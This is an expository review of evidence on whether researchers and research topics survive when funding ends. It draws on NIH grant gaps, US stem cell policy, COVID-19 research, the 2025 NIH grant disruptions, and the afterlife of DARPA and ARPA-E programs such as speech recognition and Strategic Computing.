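The literature on the doubling offers only conjecture about research topics. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that scientists who must write proposal after proposal may avoid big questions and choose manageable, fashionable ones. The Copenhagen scientists who submitted whichever project best fit a call behaved somewhat like this, but nobody has tested whether American researchers did so more often after 2003 than before. If reviewers want preliminary results and a record on the subject, as one of the Copenhagen scientists said they do, a researcher with little time and money may instead find it safest to keep the same topic.

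Larson and colleagues also consider a case closer to targeted funding, in which NIH moves money from one of its institutes to another. Total spending would not change, but each institute would have its own boom or decline, magnified by its earlier commitments. By the Rule of Four, a topic that lost or gained 5% of its money would lose or gain 20% of its new grants. If a funder increased a topic's money for a few years and then held it level, new grants on that topic would therefore probably drop suddenly, and the drop would not be a sign that researchers had lost interest.

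Differences in spending between NIH institutes could show how researchers respond when funding for their topic shrinks. Research prices rose about 13% between 2003 and 2006. Over the same period, NIH's accounts show that spending on research grants rose 7% at the cancer institute and 6% at the mental health institute, so it fell at both after adjusting for inflation. At the institute for allergy and infectious diseases, it rose 37%. If scarce funding pushes researchers toward topics with more money, some of those who built laboratories in cancer or mental health during the boom should have begun to publish on infections. If changing topics is too difficult, they should have published less on their old topics, or stopped publishing, while other researchers received the new grants.

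## Laboratories and topics that lost public money

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked grant spending records from research universities to US tax and census files. They followed people who had been paid from an NIH grant until five years after it expired. When the next grant came late, some graduate students and postdocs stopped working in the United States, while almost all the professors kept their jobs.

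### A gap between two grants

Tham and colleagues studied R01 grants that expired between fiscal 2005 and 2018 and that NIH renewed within the same fiscal year. They compared laboratories whose new money arrived on time with those that waited more than 30 days. Just over 20% of the renewed grants had a gap that long, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more. Some delays arose because NIH rejected the first application and the researcher had to revise it. Others arose because Congress passed the federal budget late and NIH held back new and renewed awards until it knew how much it could spend.

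*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) measured how such gaps affect spending. Over the two years around the expiry date, interrupted laboratories with only one R01 spent an average of 26% less per month than uninterrupted laboratories, and 94% less at the lowest point. They began cutting spending before the old grant expired and took about nine months after expiry to catch up. These figures cover only spending from NIH grants, so they exclude any emergency money from the university.

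In the later study, the share of staff in laboratories without a gap who had no US earnings rose from 4.2% in the year before expiry to 12.3% five years later. A gap added another 3 percentage points. Tham and colleagues call this an increase of almost 40% because they compare it with the 8.1-point rise without a gap. The table gives the average effect over the five years after expiry.

| Group | People in the sample | Added share with no US earnings, in percentage points (approximate 95% interval) |
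|---|---|---|
| One R01: faculty | 900 | 0.3 (−2.7 to 3.3) |
| One R01: graduate students and postdocs | 1,300 | 6.1 (1.5 to 10.7) |
| One R01: technicians and others | 2,000 | 2.6 (−0.2 to 5.5) |
| One R01: everyone | 4,200 | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Several R01s: everyone | 13,500 | −0.9 (−2.6 to 0.8) |

Tham and colleagues looked in the 2020 census for the additional people without US earnings. About half of them, and 70% of the graduate students and postdocs among them, were missing from it and had probably left the country. Most of this group also had no publications in a typical year. Many technicians would never have published anyway, but the lack of publications suggests that many of the students and postdocs had left research.

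A larger group left universities sooner than they would have otherwise. A funding gap at first lowered people's chance of working at a US university by 5 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after about two years as people in uninterrupted laboratories left too. Among people who had US earnings every year, those from interrupted laboratories earned about 20% less. They were also more likely to move to another university, but no more likely to move to a company.

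NIH did not assign the delays at random, and weaker laboratories might have had more of them. But the interrupted laboratories had published slightly more beforehand than the others, and the results barely changed when Tham and colleagues controlled for how many times each researcher had resubmitted the application. Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect, which also suggests that the missing money was the cause.

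The effect on a typical laboratory was modest. The interrupted laboratories with one R01 had about eight people each, so 3 percentage points means one additional person leaving US employment for every four laboratories. The interruptions were also mild, since every grant was renewed within the year. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effects than shorter ones, perhaps because people have to decide whether to look for another job before they know how long a gap will last. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required giving staff six months' warning if their funding was not yet secure.

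A second grant protects people's jobs but not necessarily the research topic. Suppose the engineer who sorts tumor cells has a targeted grant for gut bacteria and an open grant for tumors. When the bacteria grant runs out, she can keep her technician by moving him to the tumor project. The tax records would show no disruption, even though the work on bacteria had stopped.

### A sudden drop in one field's funding

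In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when federal money falls for a whole narrow field rather than for a single laboratory. They used the codes that the US government assigns to its funding programs, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research", and found 61 programs whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later returned to its earlier level. They then used records from 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 to identify about 1,300 people who had received more than half of their research money from one of these programs. They compared these people with 16,700 others who depended on programs without such a drop.

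On average, a program's funding fell by half and recovered in less than three years. Individual researchers' federal funding fell by 28% and stayed down even after the program's funding had recovered. A temporary cut can therefore do lasting damage. A temporary grant might similarly have a lasting benefit if researchers find it hard to go back to an old topic.

The effects came from researchers who had not recently won an award, since those who had could wait until the program recovered. The NIH-wide funding squeeze after 2003 would also have hurt researchers whose grants were badly timed.

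| Outcome, per person per year | Average | Change after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical publications | 0.302 | −0.047 (−15%) |
| Publications on basic research | 0.085 | −0.022 (−26%) |
| Publications later cited in patents | 0.043 | +0.012 (+29%) |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 percentage points (about double) |
| Chance of founding or joining a new high-tech company | 0.23% | −0.18 percentage points (about −80%) |

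The averages are low because the group includes students and staff as well as faculty. Professors accounted for the entire loss of publications. The seemingly dramatic results for patents and companies depend on very few events, since 0.23% of 1,300 people is about three a year. The year-by-year estimates for publications are also noisy, though the decline in high-impact journals is clearer.

Researchers also became about 30% less likely to work at a university, relative to an average chance of roughly one in two. That effect is much larger than the one Tham and colleagues found after a gap in a grant that NIH later renewed.

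Companies replaced part of the lost public money. In fields where companies fund research, researchers' private funding rose by 29%, and their total funding fell by only 14%. As funding shifted toward companies, researchers published less basic science, and companies received more of the patents. Companies had funded the research behind over 40% of the patents they owned.

Babina and colleagues did not measure whether people stayed on their topic. A heart researcher who replaced a federal grant with a drug company's contract might still study the heart, but work on a product instead of how heart cells develop. That researcher has stayed on the topic if it is defined broadly, but a funder that had paid for the basic science might disagree.

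### Why losing trained staff can end a topic

A principal investigator who wants to continue research on a topic after its funding ends may be unable to. In many laboratories, the principal investigator writes the proposals while students, postdocs and technicians do the experiments. Salaries are the largest expense on a grant, so the people who know how to do the work are often the first to leave when the grant ends.

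Tham and colleagues interviewed six laboratory heads. One had secured new funding, but a technician worried about the delay had already taken another job. Another compared running a laboratory to surfing, because if you fall behind the wave, "you don't have people and can't produce data." The Copenhagen scientists who were short of money described the same downward cycle, and a laboratory in it cannot easily replace the people it lost.

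Some topics depend on several skills at once. Suppose the engineer's work on gut bacteria needs a technician who can keep the bacteria alive, a postdoc who adapted the chips, and a student who can analyze the genomes. If each has a 10% chance of leaving during a gap, the chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If each has a 20% chance, it is 49%. The engineer then has to find and train a replacement after the new grant starts, which leaves less of the grant for research.

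A laboratory that loses funding is probably more likely to drop a recently adopted topic than an old one. The engineer knows the tumor work and could train a new student in it, but she may have relied on her staff for all the work on bacteria. If they leave, she may return to tumors even if she would rather study bacteria. In a young field, she may also have trouble hiring a replacement, because only people who trained in the program that just ended have the right skills.

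This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. Tham's estimates of the effect of gaps on publications were too imprecise to show whether there was one. Staff who leave may also take the topic with them. One laboratory head said that good people "get picked up by other labs", and the results on new university jobs suggest that some do. Laboratory heads also try to time appointments so that students and postdocs are due to leave around the time a grant expires.

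Universities sometimes provide bridge funding, but the people Tham and colleagues interviewed said it was usually too little to avoid losing staff. A grants administrator told Tham that universities were more willing to pay for equipment than for salaries. Topics that depend on trained people need the salaries more, because equipment can sit unused for six months while postdocs need to be paid.

### Limits on money for stem cell research

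Human embryonic stem cell research is an example of a topic that scientists still wanted to pursue when public money was limited. These cells come from early embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998 with money from the biotechnology company Geron, because Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos.

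In 2000, NIH decided that it could fund work on cells that others had already isolated, and it invited proposals. The new administration of George W. Bush put those proposals on hold. In August 2001, Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories grow and share) but not on lines created later. Most of the approved lines had been in contact with mouse cells, which made them less useful for treating people.

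The policy brought the first federal grants for this research, although it is often described as a cut. By 2005, the government was spending about $24 million a year on the research. Scientists lost money they had expected and the freedom to choose their materials. They could still study newer cell lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government paid for. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of raising money and setting up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told the magazine, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

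Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by American scientists from those by scientists elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way to silence genes that had also attracted great interest since 1998 and that the policy did not affect. In simplified form, they calculated

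*R* = (change in US stem cell papers ÷ change in foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (the same ratio for RNA interference)

where each change is the number of citing papers after the policy divided by the number before it. *R* is 1 if American stem cell research kept pace with what the comparison would predict. The second ratio allows for the fact that other countries were catching up with the United States in many fields.

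American follow-up research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in the two years after the announcement (2002 and 2003), and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

The drop in 2001 is suspiciously early for the cause that Furman and colleagues give, which is uncertainty after the presidential election of late 2000. They assume that papers appear six months to a year after a project begins, so scientists would have had to abandon projects within weeks of the election for the uncertainty to affect a full year of publications. Some of the drop may have had another cause, or may reflect the small amount of research in the field at the time.

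In a second comparison, between embryonic stem cells and other kinds of stem cells, Furman and colleagues found a significant American lag only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because scientists could easily move from one kind to the other. But such moves should have made the gap look larger, by adding American papers on other stem cells. The smaller gap suggests that American stem cell research as a whole lagged somewhat, either because the policy discouraged people from entering the field or because other countries were investing more in it.

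#### How American research recovered

A few years after the policy began, researchers at the top 25 American universities had nearly caught up, but those elsewhere had not. The leading universities could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, which had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several Harvard scientists ran separate laboratories for their embryonic stem cell work.

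American scientists could also get around the limits by working with foreign colleagues. A scientist in Britain or Israel could do the experiments that the US government would not fund, while the American partner did related work at home. The number of papers by American authors alone fell the most, while the number written with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but was unaffected after that.

State governments also funded the research, but too late to have started the recovery, which began in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to award research money, in December 2005. State funding mattered more later. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that publications followed similar trends in states with and without their own funding until about 2007. Publications then rose sharply in states that had started funding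 early, such as California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that offered none.

Vakili and colleagues concluded that the federal policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Between 1999 and 2010, American scientists contributed to 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, 34% of those on RNA interference, and 29% of those on other stem cell research.

The two studies' results are mostly compatible, although they seem to conflict. Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, only 42 of which appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if Americans had written none of those 42, their share of the total would have changed by less than one percentage point. The share for the whole period is therefore almost no help in judging the years when the lag was worst. Vakili and colleagues themselves describe a brief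 lag in the early 2000s. Furman and colleagues, by contrast, counted every paper that cited the 16 originals, probably including many on neighboring subjects.

Together, the studies are good evidence that the topic survived in the United States and weaker evidence of how much the policy delayed it. They show less about whether researchers persisted, because neither team followed individual scientists. The people publishing in 2007 may have struggled through the early years or been newcomers with private money. Gage's comment suggests that at least some established scientists held back.

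Human embryonic stem cell research was also in an unusually good position to replace public money. The subject was among the most exciting in biology, the field was small enough for donors to support, and many scientists opposed the restrictions. Furman and colleagues caution that other fields may not be able to do so as easily.

### When public interest fades as well

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared. Publications on coronaviruses surged after the outbreak and later declined, until a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), appeared in 2012 and revived interest. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Houston, has said that by 2016 his team had made a SARS vaccine but could not find the money to test it in people.

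The public emergency also ended, and that could have reduced research even without the loss of funding. With no patients, doctors could not study how the disease progressed or test whether a vaccine prevented it. Journals and universities had less reason to favor the subject, and young scientists had less reason to build a career on it. Because all these effects are combined in yearly counts of papers or grants, we can't tell from those counts how many people would have stayed if the money had continued.

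Comparing researchers whose grants expired at different times could separate the effect of money from that of fading interest. Suppose one virologist's SARS grant ended in 2005 and another's in 2008. If money kept them on the topic, the first should have left about three years earlier. If both left at the same time, fading interest is the better explanation. Babina and colleagues similarly compared people with recent awards to people without them, and found that money mattered. Of these cases, their study also most clearly isolates the effect of money, because interest in the subject had probably not collapsed. The drops in funding were temporary and showed no immediate effect on company patents and startups in the same fields.

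When a funder closes a program, researchers may find companies, states, donors or foreign partners to pay for the work if other people still want it, as the stem cell scientists did. But there may be nobody to take over if the funder was the main source of both the money and the interest in the topic.

### Researchers who turned to COVID-19

In 2020, money and urgency both increased, and scientists from many fields began to study COVID-19. Ryan Hill and colleagues provide some evidence on how these scientists fared. They found a "pivot penalty", a loss of impact when researchers move away from their earlier work. Their main analysis covered 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015. According to Nature Asia, papers that changed direction more were also less likely to be among the most-cited 5%.

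COVID-19 papers had more impact than others on average because so many people wanted the information, but the penalty for changing direction still applied to them. A specialist in respiratory viruses could benefit from the demand without a large change, while a scientist from a distant field lost some or all of that benefit because the subject was unfamiliar.

Hill and colleagues did not report how many of these scientists stayed, but their result suggests who might leave first. Let *B* be the extra attention a paper gets because its topic is urgent, and *P*(*d*) the penalty for working at a distance *d* from one's earlier research. Moving to the topic brings more attention than staying put as long as

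*B* > *P*(*d*)

When the emergency passes, *B* shrinks, and the inequality first stops holding for the scientists whose earlier work was furthest from COVID-19. Hysteresis would instead keep these scientists on the new topic. Experience could also reduce the penalty over time, because a scientist who has spent three years on COVID-19 is no longer new to it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to follow the same scientists after demand for COVID-19 research fell.

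The penalty may have other explanations. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier draft, praises the data but argues that the draft should have explored the benefits of changing direction further. The reviewer also suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. If work in an unfamiliar field takes longer to gain recognition, for example, citations from the first few years would exaggerate the penalty. Another concern is that the draft measured distance by journal instead of by field. Two journals can cover nearly the same subject, so a scientist might appear to have moved further than they had.

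The COVID-19 result still gives funders reason not to judge a new topic by the attention its first papers receive. Some of that attention may be due to the emergency, and newcomers who published well during it may have trouble winning grants once it ends.

### The NIH grants disrupted in 2025

In 2025, NIH terminated or froze thousands of grants, in many cases because the Trump administration objected to their subjects. Unlike researchers whose grants expire, those who lose a grant this way cannot plan for the end of their funding, and they may have little chance of another NIH grant on the same topic.

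*Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* (2026) compares 4,961 grants disrupted in the wave that peaked in May 2025 with 76,015 others that were active in fiscal 2024 or 2025. The disrupted grants made up about 6% of the total. After adjustment for grant type, cost, age, institution and other factors, principal investigators with no earlier NIH grant were 77% more likely to have their grant disrupted.

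That figure is uncertain. In a second analysis, which assessed all the grants as of fiscal 2024, the added risk for these researchers fell to 22%, with a 95% interval from 5% lower risk to 58% higher. The result was more consistent for people who had never held that type of grant before. Their added risk was 57% in the main analysis and 48% in the second. However, most of the disrupted grants belonged to established researchers, and first-time grant holders had only 237 of them.

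New grant holders are likely to have fewer other grants, so the evidence on funding gaps suggests that their students and postdocs are especially at risk. The effects could be worse than those Tham and colleagues measured, because the laboratories they studied all received new money within the year. But some of the 2025 grants were later reinstated, so the effects on those laboratories may have been closer to those of a funding gap.

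The analysis covers who lost grants but not what they studied afterward. It is also too soon for publications to show much about the affected topics, since many papers published in 2026 would have reported work done before the disruption. Staff records and new grant applications should show changes earlier. The most useful comparison would be between researchers on the same topic whose grants NIH reinstated and those whose grants it did not, provided the two groups were similar beforehand. Both groups would have faced the same political hostility to their subject, so a difference in how many stayed on it would be better evidence of the effect of the money itself.

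## DARPA and ARPA-E programs after their end

Researchers on a DARPA program know before they begin roughly when the money will stop, unlike those whose grants NIH cancelled in 2025, who had little time to prepare. DARPA runs about 250 programs at a time, and an archived DARPA page describes them as limited "by design" to an average of three to five years. When a program ends, DARPA moves its resources to other priorities.

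### How a DARPA program ends

DARPA has no laboratories. Its roughly 100 program managers hire companies and universities to do the research. The managers also set the milestones and typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. The person who knows a program best therefore often leaves around the time it ends or earlier.

DARPA expects someone else to pay for the next stage, a handover that defense officials call "transition". *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a study that DARPA commissioned, describes three routes. In the 1990s, about 60% of the products that reached the military went straight from DARPA to one of the services' purchasing organizations. Another 30% went through a company that first spent its own money on them, and 10% went through a military research laboratory.

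Who takes over a technology affects whether its researchers are still needed. A military laboratory that takes over an unfinished technology needs someone to keep working on it, while a purchasing office that has working equipment may have no further use for the scientists. A successful handover can therefore end research on a topic.

A program may also produce a good result that nobody buys. One program cut the price of synthetic diamond, which carries heat away from electronics, from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The military would have had to redesign its existing systems to use it, and decided the benefit was too small. Richardson expected the technology to survive, but outside the United States, because American producers had lost the market.

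DARPA had no way of promoting a product after its program ended. Even during a program, a change of manager could leave the product with no one to advocate for it. Companies complained to Richardson's team that new managers cared more about starting their own programs than about finding someone to take over the old one.

DARPA sometimes keeps funding a topic after a program on it ends. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* describes "multigenerational programs", in which the agency uses one program to build on promising results from another. In an extreme case, DARPA funded research on alternatives to standard silicon chips for decades before industry took much interest, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

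This continuity seems to help technologies get handed over successfully. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied ten randomly chosen programs that DARPA had completed. According to GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the two most important factors in a successful handover were demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. As with renewed NIH grants, a researcher who still works on the topic years later may therefore still be funded by the same agency.

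### Speech recognition after DARPA stopped paying

In 1971, Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed a goal of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to start another five-year project afterward.

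The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and two contractors, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay. Harpy came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. BBN also demonstrated a system, but nobody tested the one that SRI and System Development Corporation built together.

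DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed in advance how to test the systems, so they could not agree whether Harpy had passed. Some DARPA managers thought the program had failed. The agency closed it and did not pay for the second five years.

Companies continued speech recognition research after the DARPA program ended. IBM kept working on continuous speech, and its researchers included James and Janet Baker, who had come from the Carnegie Mellon group. The Bakers had become interested in speech recognition in 1970, as graduate students at Rockefeller University, and had moved to Carnegie Mellon because Rockefeller had neither the experts nor the computers they needed. They worked on speech recognition for more than 20 years, with a series of backers.

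| Years | Where the Bakers worked | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| To 1975 | Carnegie Mellon | DARPA |
| 1975–1979 | IBM | IBM |
| 1979 to about 1982 | Verbex Voice Systems | Exxon, its owner |
| 1982–1986 | Dragon Systems, their own company | Customers and government research contracts |
| From 1986 | Dragon Systems | The same, now including DARPA |

The Bakers chose speech recognition before they joined the DARPA program, so the funding probably did not give them their topic, though it did give them colleagues and computing power. They left Carnegie Mellon after finishing their doctorates, before the program closed. Their case looks like the lasting effect that a funder hopes for, but it doesn't show whether they would have stayed with the topic if their funding had ended.

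The Bakers relied on probabilities, such as how likely two or three words were to follow one another, while most groups in the program tried to give the computer knowledge about the speaker, the subject and the rules of English. Their system, Dragon, was a predecessor of Harpy and used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that infers something unobserved (the words) from something observed (the sounds). The leading commercial product of the late 1990s descended from this work. Hearsay's main contribution was to AI more broadly, where other researchers took up its design of separate knowledge modules that exchanged results through a shared database called a "blackboard".

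DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, after an eight-year gap. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT, four of the five main institutions from the 1970s, all took part again. Their return does not show whether they kept their speech groups together during the gap or rebuilt them when the money came back, because the scientists may have changed or worked on something else in between.

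This time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards held yearly evaluations in which everyone used the same tasks and recordings. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory. Successful techniques quickly spread to all the participants, although critics thought that the common tests discouraged other approaches.

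The tests may have helped the topic survive as much as the contracts did. Any group could compare its system with the best in the world without DARPA funding, and companies could see which methods were worth putting into a product. In 1997, Dragon Systems launched a program that took ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM followed within weeks, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. DARPA's spending on speech research declined again in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, but by then customers were buying speech recognition software.

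Those products came 26 years after Roberts's first contracts. An analyst who followed the program for five years after its end, as Mancuso and Broström followed Swedish applicants after a call, would have stopped in 1981. The program would have looked like a failure then, because DARPA had not yet returned and the Bakers were working for an oil company that was about to leave the business.

### What survived the Strategic Computing program

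The new speech money came from Strategic Computing, a much larger program that DARPA announced in 1983. DARPA committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The program also covered computer vision, language, expert systems, new chips and parallel computers, which do many calculations at once.

The founders of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative disagreed about its purpose. Robert Kahn, who then led the computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, helped center the pitch on three military systems because officials did not think they could sell Kahn's version in Washington, according to the Good Science Project. The three were an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry.

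The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988, in millions of dollars, with and without the program. The difference is the program's share.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Other federal AI research | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |

While DARPA's Strategic Computing program was running, other federal funding for AI nearly tripled, and civilian agencies' spending on basic AI research rose from $12 million to $35 million. A researcher who lost Strategic Computing money in 1988 therefore had more places to apply for funding than a speech researcher who lost DARPA money in 1976.

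The LISP machine was the clearest failure. Several companies built these expensive computers specifically to run LISP, a programming language that AI researchers developed for working with symbols and logic. The market collapsed after Sun Microsystems and others brought out general-purpose workstations that improved quickly. A longer DARPA program would probably not have saved the makers of LISP machines, because they lost their customers to a better product.

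LISP remained in use after the machines disappeared. AutoCAD, a widely used program for technical drawing, adopted a version of it, and LISP's automatic memory management influenced later languages such as Java. Whether this research survived depends on whether the topic is defined as the machines, the language or the ideas behind it.

Expert systems are harder to classify. These programs apply rules taken from human specialists, for example to diagnose blood infections. Stanford researchers began developing them in 1965, initially with NASA money, and companies bought them eagerly in the 1980s. Many buyers then found that a small change in knowledge or practice could make a system useless. Enthusiasm faded, but according to an estimate in a 1997 review, more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use.

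By then some users had begun to call expert systems "knowledge-based systems", because they thought "expert" overstated what the systems could do. Others built small expert systems into larger software without advertising them. An analyst who measured topic similarity by counting words would therefore overestimate how fast the work declined. Relabeling after a disappointment can make researchers seem to have left a topic they still work on.

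Parallel computing survived by shifting from AI to other uses. The contractors on the three military systems had trouble meeting their milestones because the AI did not work well enough or they could not fit it into a larger system. The National Research Council thinks these problems helped turn high-performance computing away from AI and toward subjects such as weather prediction. Designers of parallel computers could continue their work, but not all of the program's AI researchers could move into weather modeling.

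DARPA also kept funding AI. Its budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But in 1995 the agency spent about $60 million on an applied program for intelligent systems and software, and it paid for AI under other headings, such as combining information from different databases for military commanders. Researchers who could present their work as solving a military problem had a better chance of staying funded than those who wanted to study reasoning for its own sake.

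The lines of research that lasted tended to have other backers or a use outside the program. For example, methods for reasoning with probabilities reached millions of people through the assistant in Microsoft's Office 97. Some of the researchers behind the assistant had worked on related projects for NASA while they were students at Stanford. This pattern fits the evidence from stem cell research, where private donors and foreign partners kept American work going. But a second backer is easy to find for any research that survived, and it may not be the reason. Testing the explanation would also require looking for lines of research that had other backers and ended anyway.

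### How often a topic lasts

These histories are good evidence of how a topic can outlive its program, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often that happens, because people tend to write histories of programs that left something behind.

The bias can be large. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs start a lasting line of research, and historians write about ten of those 20 but only four of the other 80. Ten of the 14 programs with histories, or 71%, would have had lasting results, compared with 20% of all programs.

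DARPA has had many failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) lists the Falcon hypersonic vehicle, which exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute test in 2011 after much of its outer shell peeled away. In 2020, DARPA closed a satellite-launch competition without awarding the prize. Research from these failed projects may still have continued. For instance, an engineer who had worked on Falcon's shell might have spent the next decade working on heat-resistant materials elsewhere.

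Richardson and his colleagues tried to avoid the bias by tracing what happened to every program they could identify as new in fiscal 1991, except one on illegal drugs that they considered atypical. Of the 18 programs, 12 (67%) had put a product into military equipment that was in the field or under development, compared with the roughly 25% they had expected.

Twelve of the 18 programs succeeded, but in so small a sample the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 84%, and 1991 may have been an unusually good year. Nine of the programs were either partnerships with industry or efforts to fit new technology into existing equipment, and seven of these succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. Richardson's team also relied heavily on interviews with the people who had run the programs. But the team's earlier list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s, compiled from documents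 and interviews, had included only six of the 12, so the agency's records may miss many other successes.

Research can outlast the product it was meant for, so a count of successful products doesn't show how many topics survived. In the 1970s, for example, the Army decided not to buy a guided rocket for which DARPA had developed a sensor, but engineers toughened the sensor to withstand being fired from a gun and used it in an artillery shell. A count of products would include one failure and one success, although much of the work was the same. Survival also sometimes depended on luck. DARPA stopped funding SPEAKeasy, a military radio program, two and a half years early, and the program's manager found another sponsor only by chance.

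GAO later tried to assess a much larger group, the 150 programs that DARPA completed successfully between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It could not calculate a reliable success rate because DARPA had defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently.

A systematic follow-up of the researchers themselves is hard to find and may not exist. It would need a list of the people who worked on all the programs from a given year, famous or not, and a record of what they did next. Publications could supply much of that record for university scientists. But companies do most of DARPA's successful development work, and an engineer may work on a topic at a company for ten more years without publishing a paper about it. University centers are easier to track because researchers can check whether each one still exists.

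### Money that followed ARPA-E grants

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, has been studied more systematically. In August 2026, the National Academies published an assessment of the agency that Congress had requested. ARPA-E paid for it, according to the National Academies' project page (2026). *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports the assessment's finding that the agency had given $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects since 2009. The projects led to at least 173 new companies, which raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist, citing the same assessment, reports a broader total of more than $20 billion in additional funding, as well as over 1,400 patents.

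According to the AAU, an association of research universities, 258 of the 1,700 projects (about 15%) attracted private money. They shared nearly $15 billion, an average of $58 million each, though a few very successful companies probably account for much of the total.

The share of topics that continued may differ from 15%, partly because some of the 1,700 projects were still running or had only just ended. The 258 would also exclude a professor who kept working on a new battery material with a small NSF grant, but include a company that raised $100 million and spent it on a factory, even if it had closed its research laboratory. Investors fund a technology for its expected profit, which may be highest when the research is nearly finished.

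#### Companies that ARPA-E turned down

The assessment also found that companies that won ARPA-E awards later obtained more patents and more follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants, according to the Academies' announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

This is better evidence than a list of successful companies, but as with the Swedish calls, the funder may have picked the stronger applicants. The award itself may also attract investors, who can infer from it that experts have examined the technology and think it could work. According to the assessment, ARPA-E provides this kind of validation. In that case the award would help a company raise money without necessarily changing what its scientists did.

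Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes an earlier study in which Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age, including some that had never applied. After adjusting for other influences, the study found that the winners obtained patents at twice the rate of the others after their awards. Judged by survival, venture capital, and whether they had been acquired or gone public, the winners also did better as businesses than rejected applicants, but no better than startups that had not applied.

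Companies that never applied to ARPA-E did better than those it rejected, which suggests that its money was not all that mattered. The rejected applicants may have been weaker to begin with, or companies may apply to ARPA-E when their technology is too risky for private investors, so that winning brings them up to the level of safer businesses. A GAO audit supports the second explanation. Venture capital firms told the auditors that they would not back the kinds of projects ARPA-E selected, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E doesn’t duplicate private sector development, says GAO* (2012).

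With only 25 winners, Goldstein's team could also have missed a moderate advantage over non-applicants. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, told Physics Today that the team had missed $230 million in venture capital. They had also left out companies that began as university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, because they compared only startups that already existed when ARPA-E made its awards. This restriction reasonably kept the comparison to similar companies, but it excluded the academic researchers whose later topics would be most informative here.

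#### When other companies enter

According to Grist, the 2026 assessment found that about 40% of ARPA-E grants led to "crowding in", in which a startup shows that a technology is feasible and companies that ARPA-E did not fund then try to replicate it. This may be the assessment's most relevant finding on the survival of topics, because a topic can survive this way even if the original grant holder goes bankrupt.

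It is less clear how much of this entry ARPA-E caused. Many of its early grants were for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, and companies were rushing into both fields for other reasons, including China's heavy investment in manufacturing. A better estimate would compare entry into the funded technologies with entry into similar ones that ARPA-E had considered and rejected. Crowding in could also make the grants look less effective than they were when winners are compared with rejected companies, because some of the rejected companies may have prospered by copying a winner.

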